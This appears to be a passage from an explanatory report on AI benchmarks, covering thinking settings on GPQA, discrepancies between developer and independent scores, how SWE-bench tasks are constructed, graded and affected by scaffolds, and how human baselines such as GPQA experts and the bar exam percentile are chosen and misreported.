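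Rewarding only final answers also rewards correct answers that came from bad reasoning. The alternative is to reward each correct step. Recchia and colleagues describe a 2023 study by Hunter Lightman and others in which this step-by-step method solved 78% of test problems in competition mathematics, substantially more than rewarding only final answers. It is not yet known whether that advantage extends to biology or medicine, where steps are harder to label right or wrong.

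Longer reasoning at answer time helps because errors accumulate. Suppose a chemistry question takes five steps and a model gets each one right 90% of the time. It will get all five right only 59% of the time (0.9⁵). If it catches and fixes half of its errors by checking its work, each step becomes 95% reliable and it will get all five right 77% of the time (0.95⁵).

Users can turn this extended reasoning, often called thinking, on or off in many models. The table shows Vals AI's scores for five models run both ways. The last column shows roughly how much the model wrote, measured in tokens, the word fragments in which models read and write text.

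| Model | Thinking off | Thinking on | Tokens per question (off, on) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 70.0% | 76.3% | 1,860, 2,920 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 79.6% | 85.9% | 1,960, 10,490 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 76.3% | 80.3% | 2,490, 9,400 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 65.2% | 84.3% | 1,830, 6,770 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (September 2025 preview) | 81.6% | 76.5% | 6,370, 6,290 |

Turning on thinking raised scores by four to six points for three of the models and by 19 for Grok. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored lower with thinking on, but it wrote about the same amount under both settings, so the setting may have had little effect on how it worked.

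Results from the two Claude models show that longer answers explain only part of the rise. Thinking added 6.3 points to each model's score, and moving from Opus 4.1 to Opus 4.5 added 9.6 points whether thinking was on or off. These gains match exactly partly by luck, since there are only 198 questions. With thinking off, Opus 4.5 beat o1, a reasoning model, by six points. Newer models are evidently better at these questions even when they write little, perhaps because they know more or because reasoning training also improves their short answers.

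Some models offer several levels of effort instead of an on-off switch. Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, ran eight models at different levels and gave each model four attempts at every GPQA Diamond question. They counted a question as solved if any attempt succeeded. At medium effort, Inkling, an open model from Thinking Machines Lab, solved 21 questions it had failed at low effort and failed five it had solved, a net gain of 16.

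Those five losses are weak evidence that more thinking does harm. Four independent random guesses would include the right option 68% of the time, so some questions counted as solved at low effort were probably solved by luck. Sun and colleagues note that such reversals can also come from ordinary variation between runs.

They found that cost was a clearer problem. On tasks that a model could solve at every effort level, the highest level cost up to 42 times as much as the lowest across the four benchmarks they tried. At the top of the GPQA leaderboard, extra effort no longer measurably raises scores. GPT-6 Astra scored 96.3% on its "xhigh" setting and 96.1% on "max".

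### One model, several scores

Developers choose how to run their own models, so they could report flattering scores. Epoch AI ran eight leading models from 2023 to 2025 on GPQA Diamond and found no statistically significant differences between its results and the published scores. The published score for GPT-5 was 85.7%, and Epoch measured 84.5%. For Grok 4 the figures were 87.5% and 87.0%, and for DeepSeek R1 they were 71.5% and 71.7%. The largest gap in a developer's favour was 2.8 points, for Llama 4 Maverick.

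Epoch's test would have missed a small bias, though, because with standard errors of two to three points, a gap had to reach roughly four to six points to count as significant. The published scores came from the developers for seven of the eight models (Mistral's came from an outside evaluator). Six of those seven scores were higher than Epoch's, and the seven averaged 1.1 points higher. The comparison is good evidence against gross exaggeration, but developers may still gain a point or so from favourable settings.

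Settings can matter far more than that. Anthropic reported 65% for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while Epoch AI's 16 runs averaged 55%. Epoch attributed the gap to differences in how the two ran the test, but could not identify the exact cause because evaluators often don't publish their prompts and settings.

In December 2025 runs of Inspect Evals' *GPQA*, part of a collection of ready-made tests from the UK AI Security Institute, GPT-5.1 scored 65.2%. Vals AI's score for the same model is 86.6%, a difference of 21 points, or about five times the combined standard error. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 71.7% in the Inspect Evals runs and 81.6% (with thinking on) in Vals AI's. Gemini 3 Pro's scores were close, at 92.9% and 91.7%.

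The most likely explanation is that GPT-5.1 and Claude did little or no extended reasoning in the institute's runs. GPT-5.1 finished the whole set in about two minutes, while Gemini took 70. In Vals AI's runs, GPT-5.1 averaged 86 seconds per question. Inspect Evals' sample prompt also tells the model to reply with only a letter, though its documentation lists step-by-step reasoning as the default. Gemini scored 28 points higher than GPT-5.1 in the institute's runs but five points higher in Vals AI's, so someone who read only the institute's figures would think the gap between them in graduate science was much larger.

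The company hosting a model can affect its score. OpenRouter runs GPQA on the same model at different hosts because a sudden drop in score usually means that a host has configured the model badly. This may be the most dependable use left for a saturated test, since it only requires a correctly configured model's score to stay stable.

### What a near-perfect score covers

A model that scores 96% can solve short, well-posed problems across three sciences, at a level where skilled outsiders with web access mostly fail. Commentators disagree about whether to call this reasoning. From the New World's *GPQA is not a reasoning benchmark* argues that a test designed so that generalists fail must be measuring highly specific expertise. The non-experts' results support its premise, because general ability and a search engine were not enough. But turning on thinking raised most of the scores in the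 table, even though it gives a model no new facts. GPQA therefore seems to measure both specialist knowledge and the ability to apply it, and a single score can't separate them.

GPQA's multiple-choice format leaves out much of what scientists do. The specialist who writes a question picks the problem, makes sure it has an answer, supplies the relevant facts and narrows the possibilities to four. Researchers have to do that themselves, often with unreliable data and without knowing whether an answer exists. Their work also takes weeks or years, rather than the minute or two a model spends on a question.

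*SciPredict* (2026) tests whether a model can predict the outcome of an experiment, which GPQA also doesn't test. Models and human specialists answer each question twice, the second time with background knowledge supplied. Comparing the two rounds helps separate missing knowledge from poor judgement.

Other new tests are closer to research. Of those Artificial Analysis now lists, VIALS has models interpret scientific images, and Terminal-Bench-Science has them carry out 70 research workflows. FrontierPhysics requires a literature review, simulations or analyses, and a manuscript. All three take place on a computer, so they also don't test the handling of samples and instruments.

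## How software-repair tasks are built and graded

SWE-bench gives a model credit only if the code it wrote works when run, whereas MMMU and GPQA give credit for choosing the right letter. Two quite different repairs can both succeed on SWE-bench because the grader doesn't compare the code with an answer key. The tasks and the grading come from the way programmers normally share work on GitHub.

A repository is a project's folder of code, together with a record of every past change to it. When users find a fault or want a new feature, they open an issue, a written post that others can reply to. To resolve the issue, a programmer writes a patch, which lists the lines to delete from the code and the lines to add. The programmer then submits the patch as a pull request, a proposal to change the project's official code. The project's maintainers, the people who run it, discuss the proposal and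 may ask for changes. If they are satisfied, they merge it, which makes the patch part of the official code.

Programmers check their work with unit tests, which are short programs that each run one small part of the code on a known input and check the result. A test for a function that converts Celsius to Fahrenheit might check that an input of 100 returns 212. Large projects build up hundreds or thousands of tests and rerun them after changes, because a patch that fixes one fault can easily cause another. Careful programmers also add a new test with each fix so that they'll notice if the same fault returns.

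### From pull requests to tasks

SWE-bench relies on programmers' habit of adding tests when they fix a problem. If a merged pull request closes an issue and adds tests, the issue can serve as the question and the tests can be used to grade any answer. The programmer's own patch, known as the gold patch, shows that the issue can be solved.

For *SWE-bench*, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) collected 93,139 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects, including the web framework Django and the plotting library Matplotlib. They kept the 11,407 that maintainers had merged, that resolved an issue and that changed at least one test file.

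The team then tested every remaining candidate. They restored the project to its state before the fix, installed it, added the new tests and ran them. Then they applied the gold patch and ran the tests again. They kept a candidate only if at least one test failed before the patch and passed after it. They also discarded candidates whose tests appeared to call a function that the gold patch had introduced, because a model would have had to guess the function's name. This left 2,294 tasks, about one pull request in 40.

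In the median task, the issue is 140 words long and the project has almost 1,900 files and 400,000 lines of code. The gold patch changes about 15 lines, usually within a single function, so much of the work is finding the code to change.

### The grading rule

The grader applies the model's patch and runs two groups of hidden tests. Fail-to-pass tests failed before the gold patch and passed after it, so they check whether the model fixed the fault. Pass-to-pass tests passed both before and after the gold patch, so they check whether the model broke something that used to work. A task counts as resolved only if every test in both groups passes, and the score is the percentage of tasks resolved.

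A patch gets no credit for partial success. The median task has one fail-to-pass test and 51 pass-to-pass tests, and a patch that passes 51 of the 52 scores the same as no patch. A test that doesn't run counts as failed.

The rule is lenient in another way, because the grader runs only the test files that the original pull request changed. A patch may pass even if it breaks a part of the project that those tests don't cover. The tests also don't measure whether the code is readable or efficient. Jimenez and colleagues warned that models' code is often worse than people's in both respects, which matters when maintainers decide whether to accept it.

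### One repair from report to verdict

OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reprints a short task from SymPy, a Python library that does algebra with symbols. The program crashed when a user ran `kernS`, a function that turns typed text into an algebraic expression, on `(2*x)/(x-1)`. The issue contains the few lines of code that caused the crash, the line where it happened (`hit = kern in s`) and the error message, which means that the program used `kern` before giving it a value.

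The model gets this text and SymPy's code as it stood before the fix, typically well over a thousand files. It has to find `kernS`, read the lines above the crash and determine that they don't assign a value to `kern` for some inputs. One possible repair is to skip the faulty line in those cases.

The grader then adds the hidden test, which checks that `kernS("(2*x)/(x-1)")` equals `2*x/(x-1)`. This test crashes on the old code, so it fails. If it passes on the repaired code, and every older test in the group passes too, the model has resolved the task. This adds 0.2 percentage points to its score on a set of 500 tasks.

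The test compares the result with the correct expression, so a patch that suppressed the crash and returned nothing would fail. But because the test uses the same expression the user reported, a patch that handled only that expression would pass.

Early models often failed in more ordinary ways. In a task from Sphinx, a program that produces documentation, a user reported that the "Other Parameters" section came out wrong when a certain setting was on. SWE-Llama, a model that Jimenez and colleagues had trained for such repairs, edited the right function but wrote it as if the setting were always on. The gold patch checks the setting first. SWE-Llama's code failed a test that ran with the setting off, so the task counted as failed.

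### Why the first scores were so low

The best model in the first published results, Anthropic's Claude 2, resolved 1.96% of the tasks. A search program chose files that shared words with the issue and put them in the prompt, and the model had to write a patch in one attempt, without exploring the repository. With a limit of 27,000 tokens, the search found none of the files that the gold patch changed in almost half of the tasks.

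Better searching alone would not have solved most of the tasks, though. When the researchers gave Claude 2 exactly the files that the gold patch changed, its score rose only to 4.8%. Showing it only the lines around the fix in those files raised the score to 5.9%. Claude 2 also had trouble formatting patches. In the original runs, the grader could apply only 43% of its patches to the code.

Claude 2's score fell from 1.96% to 1.22% when the amount of retrieved code it was given rose from 13,000 to 50,000 tokens, even though the larger amount was more likely to include the right files.

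### How OpenAI chose the 500 verified tasks

Some tasks were close to impossible for reasons unrelated to skill. In one from the machine-learning library scikit-learn, a user pointed out that a function ignored its `copy` option and asked whether this was a mistake. The maintainers decided to phase the option out, and the hidden test requires a warning in the exact words they chose in the pull request discussion, which the model never sees.

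To remove such tasks, OpenAI had 93 software developers with Python experience review 1,699 tasks drawn at random from the original set. Three developers separately rated each task from 0 to 3 on how underspecified the issue was and how likely the fail-to-pass tests were to reject valid solutions. OpenAI dropped a task if any reviewer gave it a 2 or 3 on either scale or reported another serious problem.

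The reviewers found underspecified issues in 38.3% of tasks and potentially unfair tests in 61.1%. Because of these and other problems, OpenAI dropped 68.3% of the tasks, which left about 540. To choose the final 500, OpenAI kept as many as possible of the tasks that the reviewers expected to take more than an hour and picked the rest at random.

GPT-4o scored 33.2% on the new set, up from 16% on the original. Averaged over several scaffolds, scores also rose among tasks of similar estimated difficulty, as they should if the reviewers had removed impossible tasks rather than hard ones. An easier mix of tasks might still explain part of GPT-4o's increase.

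Judging by the two scores, the reviewers also appear to have rejected some sound tasks. If the tasks that passed review make up 31.7% of the original set and GPT-4o solves 33.2% of them, they contribute 10.5 points to its overall score of 16%. The other 5.5 points must come from tasks the reviewers would have rejected, so GPT-4o solved roughly 8% of those. OpenAI acknowledged that the filter was probably too strict, and its later audit found that the filter also let some faulty tasks through.

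### What the 500 tasks consist of

Brand and Denain (2025) reviewed the set for Epoch AI in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* The developers estimated that an experienced engineer who knew the code could finish 39% of the tasks in under 15 minutes and another 52% in under an hour. Only three tasks would take more than four hours.

The gold patches are correspondingly small. They change an average of five lines in the quickest group, 14 in tasks of 15 minutes to an hour, and 50 in tasks of one to four hours. Weighting these averages by the number of tasks in each group gives an overall average of 13 to 14 lines, compared with 33 in the original set.

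The time estimates may be too low. METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, had engineers fix four of the tasks rated under 15 minutes, and the fixes took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. Four tasks are too few to correct the estimates, and Brand and Denain note that the engineers may not have known the code well.

Bug fixes make up 87% of the tasks, feature requests 9%, and reorganisation of existing code 4%. Django supplies nearly half of the tasks, up from 37% in the original set, and the five largest projects supply more than 80%. A model that is good at Django can therefore score well overall without being equally good at Python projects in general.

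Half the issues in the set date from 2020 or earlier, and some are about 12 years old. The gold patches have been public for just as long, so a model may have seen them in training.

Some issues include a suggested fix. Critics call this a "solution leak" that makes the benchmark unrealistically easy. Brand and Denain disagree, because users often suggest fixes in real bug reports and many projects ask them to. They are right about realism, but a model given a suggested fix may only have to check and apply it, and the score doesn't distinguish this from working out a repair alone.

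Brand and Denain concluded that near-perfect scores would be strong evidence that models can independently fix small and medium-sized issues in Python repositories. That is a considerable ability, but the tasks include little design work.

### How the scaffold changes the score

A scaffold lets current models write a patch in steps, much as a programmer does. In Epoch AI's standard scaffold, the model takes one action at a time, such as searching for a word, opening a file, changing a line or running the program. After each action, it receives the result and a count of the tokens it has left, then chooses the next action, until it submits its repair or exceeds its limit of 2 million tokens of new text. Epoch AI blocks internet access and deletes the project's history from after the issue, since a model could otherwise look up the gold patch.

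Other scaffolds provide more help. SWE-agent, from the Princeton University group that made SWE-bench, has a viewer that shows 100 lines at a time and an editor that checks each change for obvious errors. Some scaffolds have the model write several patches and then pick the most promising one. Agentless takes the model through a fixed series of steps instead of letting it choose its own actions.

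The table shows how much the choice can matter. The GPT-4 figures come from OpenAI and are for SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 more self-contained tasks. The other figures come from Brand and Denain and are for SWE-bench Verified.

| Model | Lower score (scaffold) | Higher score (scaffold) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2.7% (early file-retrieval system) | 28.3% (CodeR) | 25.6 points |
| GPT-4o | 23% (SWE-agent) | 33.2% (Agentless) | 10.2 points |
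| DeepSeek R1-0528 | 33% (Epoch AI's 2025 scaffold) | 57.6% (Agentless, run by DeepSeek) | 24.6 points |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 62.3% (without custom scaffold) | 70.2% (custom scaffold) | 7.9 points |

Part of the difference comes from how well the model fits the scaffold. In Epoch AI's 2025 runs, some models often failed to call the tools correctly, which ended the attempt whether or not they could have fixed the bug. Developers train models with particular tools in mind, and a model can do badly with unfamiliar ones.

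Brand and Denain argued that scores on Verified reflect the scaffold as much as the model. The table supports this for only some comparisons. Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its weaker scaffold beat GPT-4o with its stronger one by 29 points, more than any scaffold in the table added.

*Dissecting the SWE-Bench Leaderboards* (Martinez and Franch, 2026) examined 178 entries on the public leaderboards for Lite and Verified and found that no one type of scaffold design consistently did best. The entries came from 80 approaches, ranging from a single model following a script to teams of agents that jointly chose their next steps. The leaderboards did not require entrants to explain how they had obtained their results, so outsiders often can't tell how much the scaffold contributed to a score.

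Scaffold changes make scores hard to compare over time. After upgrading its scaffold in February 2026, Epoch AI reran important models and restricted its main chart to results from the new version. Anyone comparing Epoch's 2025 and 2026 scores would mistake some of the scaffold's contribution for progress in the models.

Comparisons between companies have the same weakness. In *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*, Marie (2026) looked at the tables that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI published with new models in one week of September. Google and Meta said they took many of their rivals' scores from leaderboards or the rivals' own announcements, and OpenAI's table repeated whole blocks of figures from Anthropic's. On AutomationBench, a different test of agents, Claude Opus 5 scored 26.9% in Anthropic's table and 50.3% in Meta's. A gap that large almost certainly comes from differences in the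 setup or the version of the test.

Evaluators don't always run the same tasks, either. Epoch AI leaves out 16 of the 500 because they don't run reliably on its computers, and OpenAI used 477 for GPT-5. This probably matters much less. Leaving out the same 16 tasks as Epoch would lower GPT-5 Mini's score on a public leaderboard only from 59.9% to 59.8%.

### SWE-bench Pro

As scores on Verified rose, Scale AI built a harder set. Deng, Da and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-Bench Pro*, noted that 161 of the 500 Verified tasks need changes to only one or two lines. They excluded such small edits, and their gold patches change an average of 107 lines across 4.1 files. They also aimed to take no more than 100 tasks from any one project, so no project would dominate the set as Django does in Verified.

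Pro has 1,865 tasks from 41 projects, in three parts:

- **Public:** 731 tasks from 11 open-source projects, which anyone can run.
- **Held-out:** 858 tasks from 12 other open-source projects. Scale AI keeps these private so that it can later check whether developers have fitted their models to the public tasks.
- **Commercial:** 276 tasks from the private code of 18 startups. Scale AI publishes scores on these but not the tasks.

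The open-source projects use licences that make it legally awkward for companies to include the code in commercial products. Deng and colleagues hoped this would discourage AI developers from training on it.

Long tasks are harder to specify, so people rewrote the issues and added a list of requirements. If the tests depend on a particular name for a function or web address, the task description includes it. This avoids failures like the one over scikit-learn's warning, but it also removes some of the difficulty of real work, where a programmer often has to find out what the user wants. Pro mainly tests whether a model can carry out a large, detailed request.

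Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the paper's best score on the public tasks, 43.6%. Scores were far lower on the commercial tasks, where Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 42.7% to 9.1% and GPT-5 at its high setting from 41.8% to 15.7%. Deng and colleagues attributed the gap to the difficulty of navigating company code. Another possible reason is that the models had never seen that code, and the scores alone aren't enough to distinguish the two explanations.

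Results on Pro also show that the best scaffold depends on the tasks. GPT-4o had its best result on Verified with Agentless, but Deng and colleagues found that Agentless had trouble with changes to several files and scored poorly on Pro. They used SWE-agent for their main results.

### Other languages and newer issues

Verified contains only Python tasks. Multi-SWE-bench applies the same method to 1,632 tasks in seven other languages, including Java, Rust and C++. SWE-bench Multilingual has 300 tasks in nine languages, and SWE-bench Multimodal adds screenshots and design sketches to the issues. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, Claude Opus 5 scored 89.5% on Multilingual, so its skill extends well beyond Python, but it scored only 59.4% on Multimodal.

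Researchers can also replace old tasks with new ones. Jimenez and colleagues designed their method so that others could rerun it on recent pull requests and test models on issues that appeared after the models were trained. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a paper on agents that carry out long tasks, lists one benchmark that can be refreshed this way, SWE-MERA. But when tasks are replaced, scores from different months are no longer based on the same tasks.

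### How scores have risen

On the original 2,294 tasks, the best score rose from 1.96% in October 2023 to about 20% in August 2024. Much of this early progress came from scaffolds. According to Marie, one scaffold, SWE-agent, raised GPT-4 Turbo's score by 10.7 points without changing the model.

Most developers then moved to Verified. The 4.4% that Stanford HAI gives as the 2023 score on Verified must have been calculated later, because the set did not exist until August 2024. That score is a little over twice Claude 2's score on the original tasks, about the same ratio as between GPT-4o's two scores. Joining the original series to the Verified series should therefore produce a jump of about that size even if the models have not improved.

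Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, in *Project Glasswing*. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that the model had scored 93.9% on Verified, compared with 80.8% for Claude Opus 4.6. It failed about 30 tasks, down from 96 for Opus 4.6. Anthropic confirmed the 93.9% in its June system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Scores have since risen only slightly, to 96.0% in July, and Anthropic's September system card no longer includes Verified.

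Pro scores rose even faster. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, the best score on the public tasks went from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. The 80.3% matches Anthropic's June figure for Mythos 5, so the eight months began in about October 2025.

| Tasks | Date | Score | System | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | October 2023 | 1.96% | Claude 2 with retrieved files | Jimenez and colleagues |
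| Original | August 2024 | 20% | Best leaderboard entry | OpenAI |
| Verified | August 2024 | 33.2% | GPT-4o with Agentless | OpenAI |
| Verified | April 2026 | 93.9% | Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic |
| Verified | June 2026 | 95.5% | Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic |
| Pro (public) | About October 2025 | 23.3% | Best model at the time | OpenAI |
| Pro (public) | June 2026 | 80.3% | Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic |
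| Pro (public) | September 2026 | 81.2% | Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic |

The 57-point rise on Pro probably overstates the models' progress. It starts from 23.3%, but Deng and colleagues also list a score of 43.6%, for Claude Sonnet 4.5, from about the same time. The lower score may come from runs with tighter limits, since Deng and colleagues stopped any attempt that had cost $2 for part of their analysis. Measured from 43.6%, the rise is about 37 points, which is still very fast for eight months.

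Progress on Pro then slowed. Fable 5.1 scored 81.2% in September, less than a point above Mythos 5's score in June. That gain is smaller than the standard error, which is about 1.4 points for 731 tasks at that level. Faulty tasks may partly explain the slowdown, as OpenAI estimates that about 30% of Pro's tasks are broken. Not every developer had reached this level, as GPT-5.6 Sol scored 64.6% in Anthropic's September table. Some of that gap may come from differences in scaffold, because Anthropic generally takes rivals' scores from their own reports or from leaderboards.

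## How scores are compared with human performance

It is hard to tell whether a score of 81% is impressive without knowing how people would do on the same tasks, so announcements and news reports often compare a model's score with a human baseline. Whether the model appears to outperform people can depend on how that baseline was obtained.

### What a human baseline has to specify

The "expert performance" shown on a chart could be the experts' average score, the share of questions a majority of them got right, or the share at least one of them got right. If three specialists each have a 65% chance of getting any question right, independently of the others, these figures will be about 65%, 72% and 96%.

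In *Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency* (2025), Kevin Wei, Patricia Paskov and colleagues reviewed 115 human baselines from AI evaluations and drew up a checklist for future ones. They concluded that existing methods were neither rigorous nor well documented enough to support firm claims that models outperform people. For a baseline to be usable, researchers have to report who the participants were, how they were recruited and paid, how long they had, which tools they could use and how many attempts they got.

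Human scores can depend on how much time people are given. On LongBench v2, a test of questions about very long documents, experts scored 53.7% and the best model scored 57.7%, according to Stanford HAI. The experts had 15 minutes per question and might have done much better with a whole afternoon. Pay also matters, because people who earn the same whether they are right or wrong have less reason to persist with a hard question.

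*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risk, similarly requires developers to give the number of human participants, their qualifications and how they were recruited, and to report any differences between the test people took and the one the model took. If the human figure is neither an average nor the same statistic as the model's score, developers must justify the choice. Those without a human baseline must explain why one would not be appropriate or feasible.

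Few benchmark reports include a human baseline and state the time limit people were given. *HumanVQA* (2026) includes an audit of 101 reports on benchmarks that combine images and text. Only 49 had a human baseline, and only one of those stated a time limit.

### Four figures for experts on GPQA

At least four figures circulate as the accuracy of human experts on GPQA.

| Figure | Who answered | Questions |
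|---|---|---|
| 65% | The specialists who checked the questions | Extended set (546) |
| 74% | The same specialists, not counting clear mistakes they recognised afterwards | Extended set |
| 69.7% | People with PhDs whom OpenAI recruited in 2024 | Diamond set (198) |
| 81.2% | The original specialist checkers | Diamond set |

Sources often confuse the human baselines for GPQA. One Inspect Evals page gives both 65% and 69.7% and attributes the second figure to the GPQA paper, although it comes from OpenAI's launch of o1. Stanford HAI uses 81.2%.

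The 74% reflects more lenient scoring than models receive. Specialists did not lose marks for slips they admitted after seeing the explanation, whereas all of a model's careless errors count.

The 81.2% is too high for a different reason. The checkers' answers helped decide which questions entered the Diamond set and were then used to calculate the score. As an extreme example, suppose all questions are equally hard and every specialist has a 65% chance of answering each one correctly. Two specialists will both be right on 42% of the questions (0.65²). If the makers keep only those questions, the specialists' recorded score is 100%, but a new specialist would still score 65%.

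The real figure is below 100%, so the GPQA team must have included some questions that a checker first got wrong, presumably where the checker accepted the answer after reading the explanation. Real questions also vary in clarity, and removing unclear ones should raise new specialists' scores too. But the bias is probably still large, because OpenAI's recruits, who had no part in choosing the questions, scored 11.5 points lower on the same set.

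This makes 69.7% the best of the four figures to compare with Diamond scores, though it is far from ideal. OpenAI published little about how many people took part or under what conditions. If one person answered each question, the standard error is about 3.3 points.

The choice of human figure mattered most in late 2024. In Vals AI's runs, o1 scored 73.2%, which is above two of the four figures and below the other two. OpenAI's o3 scored 87.7%, above all four, and every leading model today also scores above all four.

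All four figures also describe panels of people who mostly answered questions in their own field. A physicist who scored 65% in physics and, like GPQA's non-experts, 34% in chemistry and biology would score 44% overall if the three sciences counted equally. A model that scores 96% across all three therefore has a breadth that no individual in these comparisons showed.

### Who MMMU's experts were

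MMMU's human experts were 90 university students in their final year, three for each of the 30 subjects. Each student answered the 30 validation questions in their own subject and could use textbooks but not the internet. Yue and colleagues reported scores of 76.2% for the worst experts, 82.6% for the middle ones and 88.6% for the best. Because these students had not yet graduated, "expert" implies much less expertise here than on GPQA.

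No student answered all 900 questions, so the "best expert" can't be one person. The 88.6% most likely combines the top scorer in each subject. If so, luck could explain most of the top scorers' lead over their classmates. For a student whose true level is 82.6%, a score on 30 questions has a standard error of 6.9 points. On average, the best of three equally able students scores about 0.85 standard errors above their true level, and the worst scores about the same distance below it. That would put the best at 88.5% and the worst at 76.7%, very close to the published figures. Luck matters less when some questions are very easy and others very hard, so part of the spread may be real, but the top scorers may still have been little better than their classmates.

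Stanford HAI compares models with the best experts' score of 88.6%, presumably because it is the most demanding of the three figures. Of the 14 models in its February 2026 chart, nine beat the middle experts but none beat the best, with the leader, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, falling 0.4 points short. On GPQA, Stanford HAI uses the checkers' average instead, so it holds models to different standards when it compares them with "human experts" on the two benchmarks.

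The models in the chart also took a revised exam, MMMU-Pro, while the students answered the original questions. The MMMU-Pro team used the students' original answers, rather than new tests of people, to estimate that the best experts would score 85.4% on the revised exam. Four models in the chart beat that estimate. Claude Fable 5.1's score of 90.6%, from September 2026, is higher than all of these figures.

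### Why SWE-bench has no human score

People wrote the gold patches in SWE-bench, and all of them pass the hidden tests because Jimenez and colleagues discarded any task whose patch did not make a failing test pass. The 100% pass rate is therefore not a valid human baseline. The programmers who wrote the patches could also discuss them with maintainers, revise them and write the tests themselves, none of which a model can do.

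Measuring a human baseline would require engineers to attempt the tasks without seeing the gold patch or the tests. No group has done this for the full set. The 93 developers who reviewed tasks for OpenAI did not have to solve them.

The closest thing to a trial with engineers is METR's timing exercise, which, according to Brand and Denain, covered only six of the 500 issues. It measured how long repairs took, not how often engineers would pass the hidden tests, so its results can't be compared with a model's percentage score.

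The time required is probably the main obstacle. Based on the midpoints of the reviewers' estimated time ranges, one engineer would need roughly 300 hours, or nearly two months of full-time work, to attempt all 500 tasks. METR's timings suggest it could take much longer.

### How 80% became "near 100%"

Despite this, Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026) describes progress on SWE-bench Verified relative to a human baseline. Its first takeaway is that performance rose in a single year "from 60% to near 100% of meeting the human baseline". The figures come from a chart that puts 11 benchmarks on one scale. For each year, Stanford HAI divides the best model's score s by the human baseline b:

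R = 100 × s / b

A result of 105 means that the model scored 5% higher than the human baseline. On GPQA Diamond, the best 2025 score was 93% and the baseline was 81.2%, which gives a result of 115. With OpenAI's 69.7% as the baseline, the same model would get 133. The height of a line on the chart therefore depends on which people set the baseline as well as on the model.

Neither the chart's footnote nor the appendix on technical performance gives the value of b for SWE-bench Verified, but it can be estimated from reported scores. Anthropic reported 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, among the highest scores that year. If "near 100%" means 95% to 100% of the baseline, b is between about 81% and 85%. The 60% for 2024 then corresponds to a raw score of 49% to 51%, which fits the 49% that Anthropic reported for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in October 2024.

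The estimate does not fit Stanford HAI's previous edition, which gave o3's 71.7% as the top score for 2024. With a baseline of 81% to 85%, that score would appear on the chart as 84% to 89%. It would appear as 60% only if the baseline were about 120%, which is impossible. The chart may have left out o3, which OpenAI had announced but not yet released. The source of the baseline is still unclear, and readers cannot check whether it represents real engineers.

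Other descriptions of the result soon dropped the words "of meeting the human baseline". Elsewhere in the same publication, Stanford HAI wrote that performance rose from about 60% to "close to 100%", having explained the scale earlier on the page. A summary reprinted in OODA Loop's *The 2026 AI Index Report* describes the rise as "from 60% to near 100% in a single year" without mentioning a baseline. The Decoder's *Stanford's AI Index 2026 shows rapid progress, growing safety concerns* reported much the same.

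Opus 4.5 scored 80.9%, failing about 95 of the 500 tasks, but readers of those versions would naturally conclude that models could solve almost every task by the end of 2025. The mistaken version became roughly true several months after it appeared, when raw scores reached the mid-90s in 2026.

In *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR openly rescaled models' scores against human performance. It asked four project maintainers whether they would accept patches written by models, along with 47 human-written patches that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers approved only 68% of the human-written patches, so METR divided the models' approval rates by 68%. A model with a raw rate of 34% gets an adjusted score of 50%.

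Because METR published the 68% baseline, readers can undo the adjustment or test how much it matters. The baseline comes from only 47 patches, so its standard error is about 7 points. Moving it that much in either direction would put the adjusted 50% anywhere from 45% to 56%. A human baseline also depends on the grader, since maintainers were satisfied with only about two-thirds of the human patches, while patches of this kind always pass the hidden tests.

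### The bar exam and the 90th percentile

Professional exams have a human baseline because thousands of people take them under controlled conditions. The best-known comparison uses the Uniform Bar Exam, which many US states use to license lawyers. Over two days, candidates answer 200 multiple-choice questions, write six essays and complete two practical tasks, such as drafting a memo from a file of documents, for a maximum score of 400.

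When OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March 2023, it reported that the model had scored 298 on a simulated Uniform Bar Exam, at about the 90th percentile. Its predecessor, GPT-3.5, had scored 213, at about the 10th percentile. Many people took this to mean that GPT-4 was better than nine out of ten new lawyers.

A percentile is the share of a particular group that scored lower, so it changes with the group. In *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance* (2024), Eric Martínez traced GPT-4's 90th percentile to score conversions from February sittings in Illinois. Many February candidates are retaking the exam after failing in July, and they score much lower than candidates in general. Martínez then compared GPT-4 with other groups.

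| Compared with | Percentile, whole exam | Percentile, written part |
|---|---|---|
| February candidates | About 90th | Not given |
| July candidates | Below 69th | About 48th |
| First-time candidates | About 62nd | About 42nd |
| Candidates who passed | About 48th | About 15th |

GPT-4's score is 298 in every row. The percentiles in the last two rows differ because the last row excludes candidates who failed. If GPT-4 was at the 62nd percentile of first-time candidates, 38% of them scored higher, and all of those must have passed. With a pass rate of 73%, those 38 out of every 100 candidates make up 52% of those who passed, which puts GPT-4 at the 48th percentile.

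The right comparison group depends on the claim. July or first-time candidates are a sensible group for judging GPT-4 as an exam-taker. For a claim about lawyers, the group should be people who passed. Compared with them, GPT-4 was average overall and weak on the written part, which is closer to what lawyers do than the multiple-choice part.

Martínez also questioned the essay marks. He reproduced the multiple-choice result, but the essay graders had not followed the official marking procedure. This casts doubt on the score of 298, though probably not on whether GPT-4 passed. In the detailed study behind the result, Daniel Martin Katz and colleagues gave it 157 points for multiple choice and 140 for writing, a total of 297. New York's pass mark is 266, so GPT-4 would have failed there only if the graders had overrated its writing by more than 31 points.

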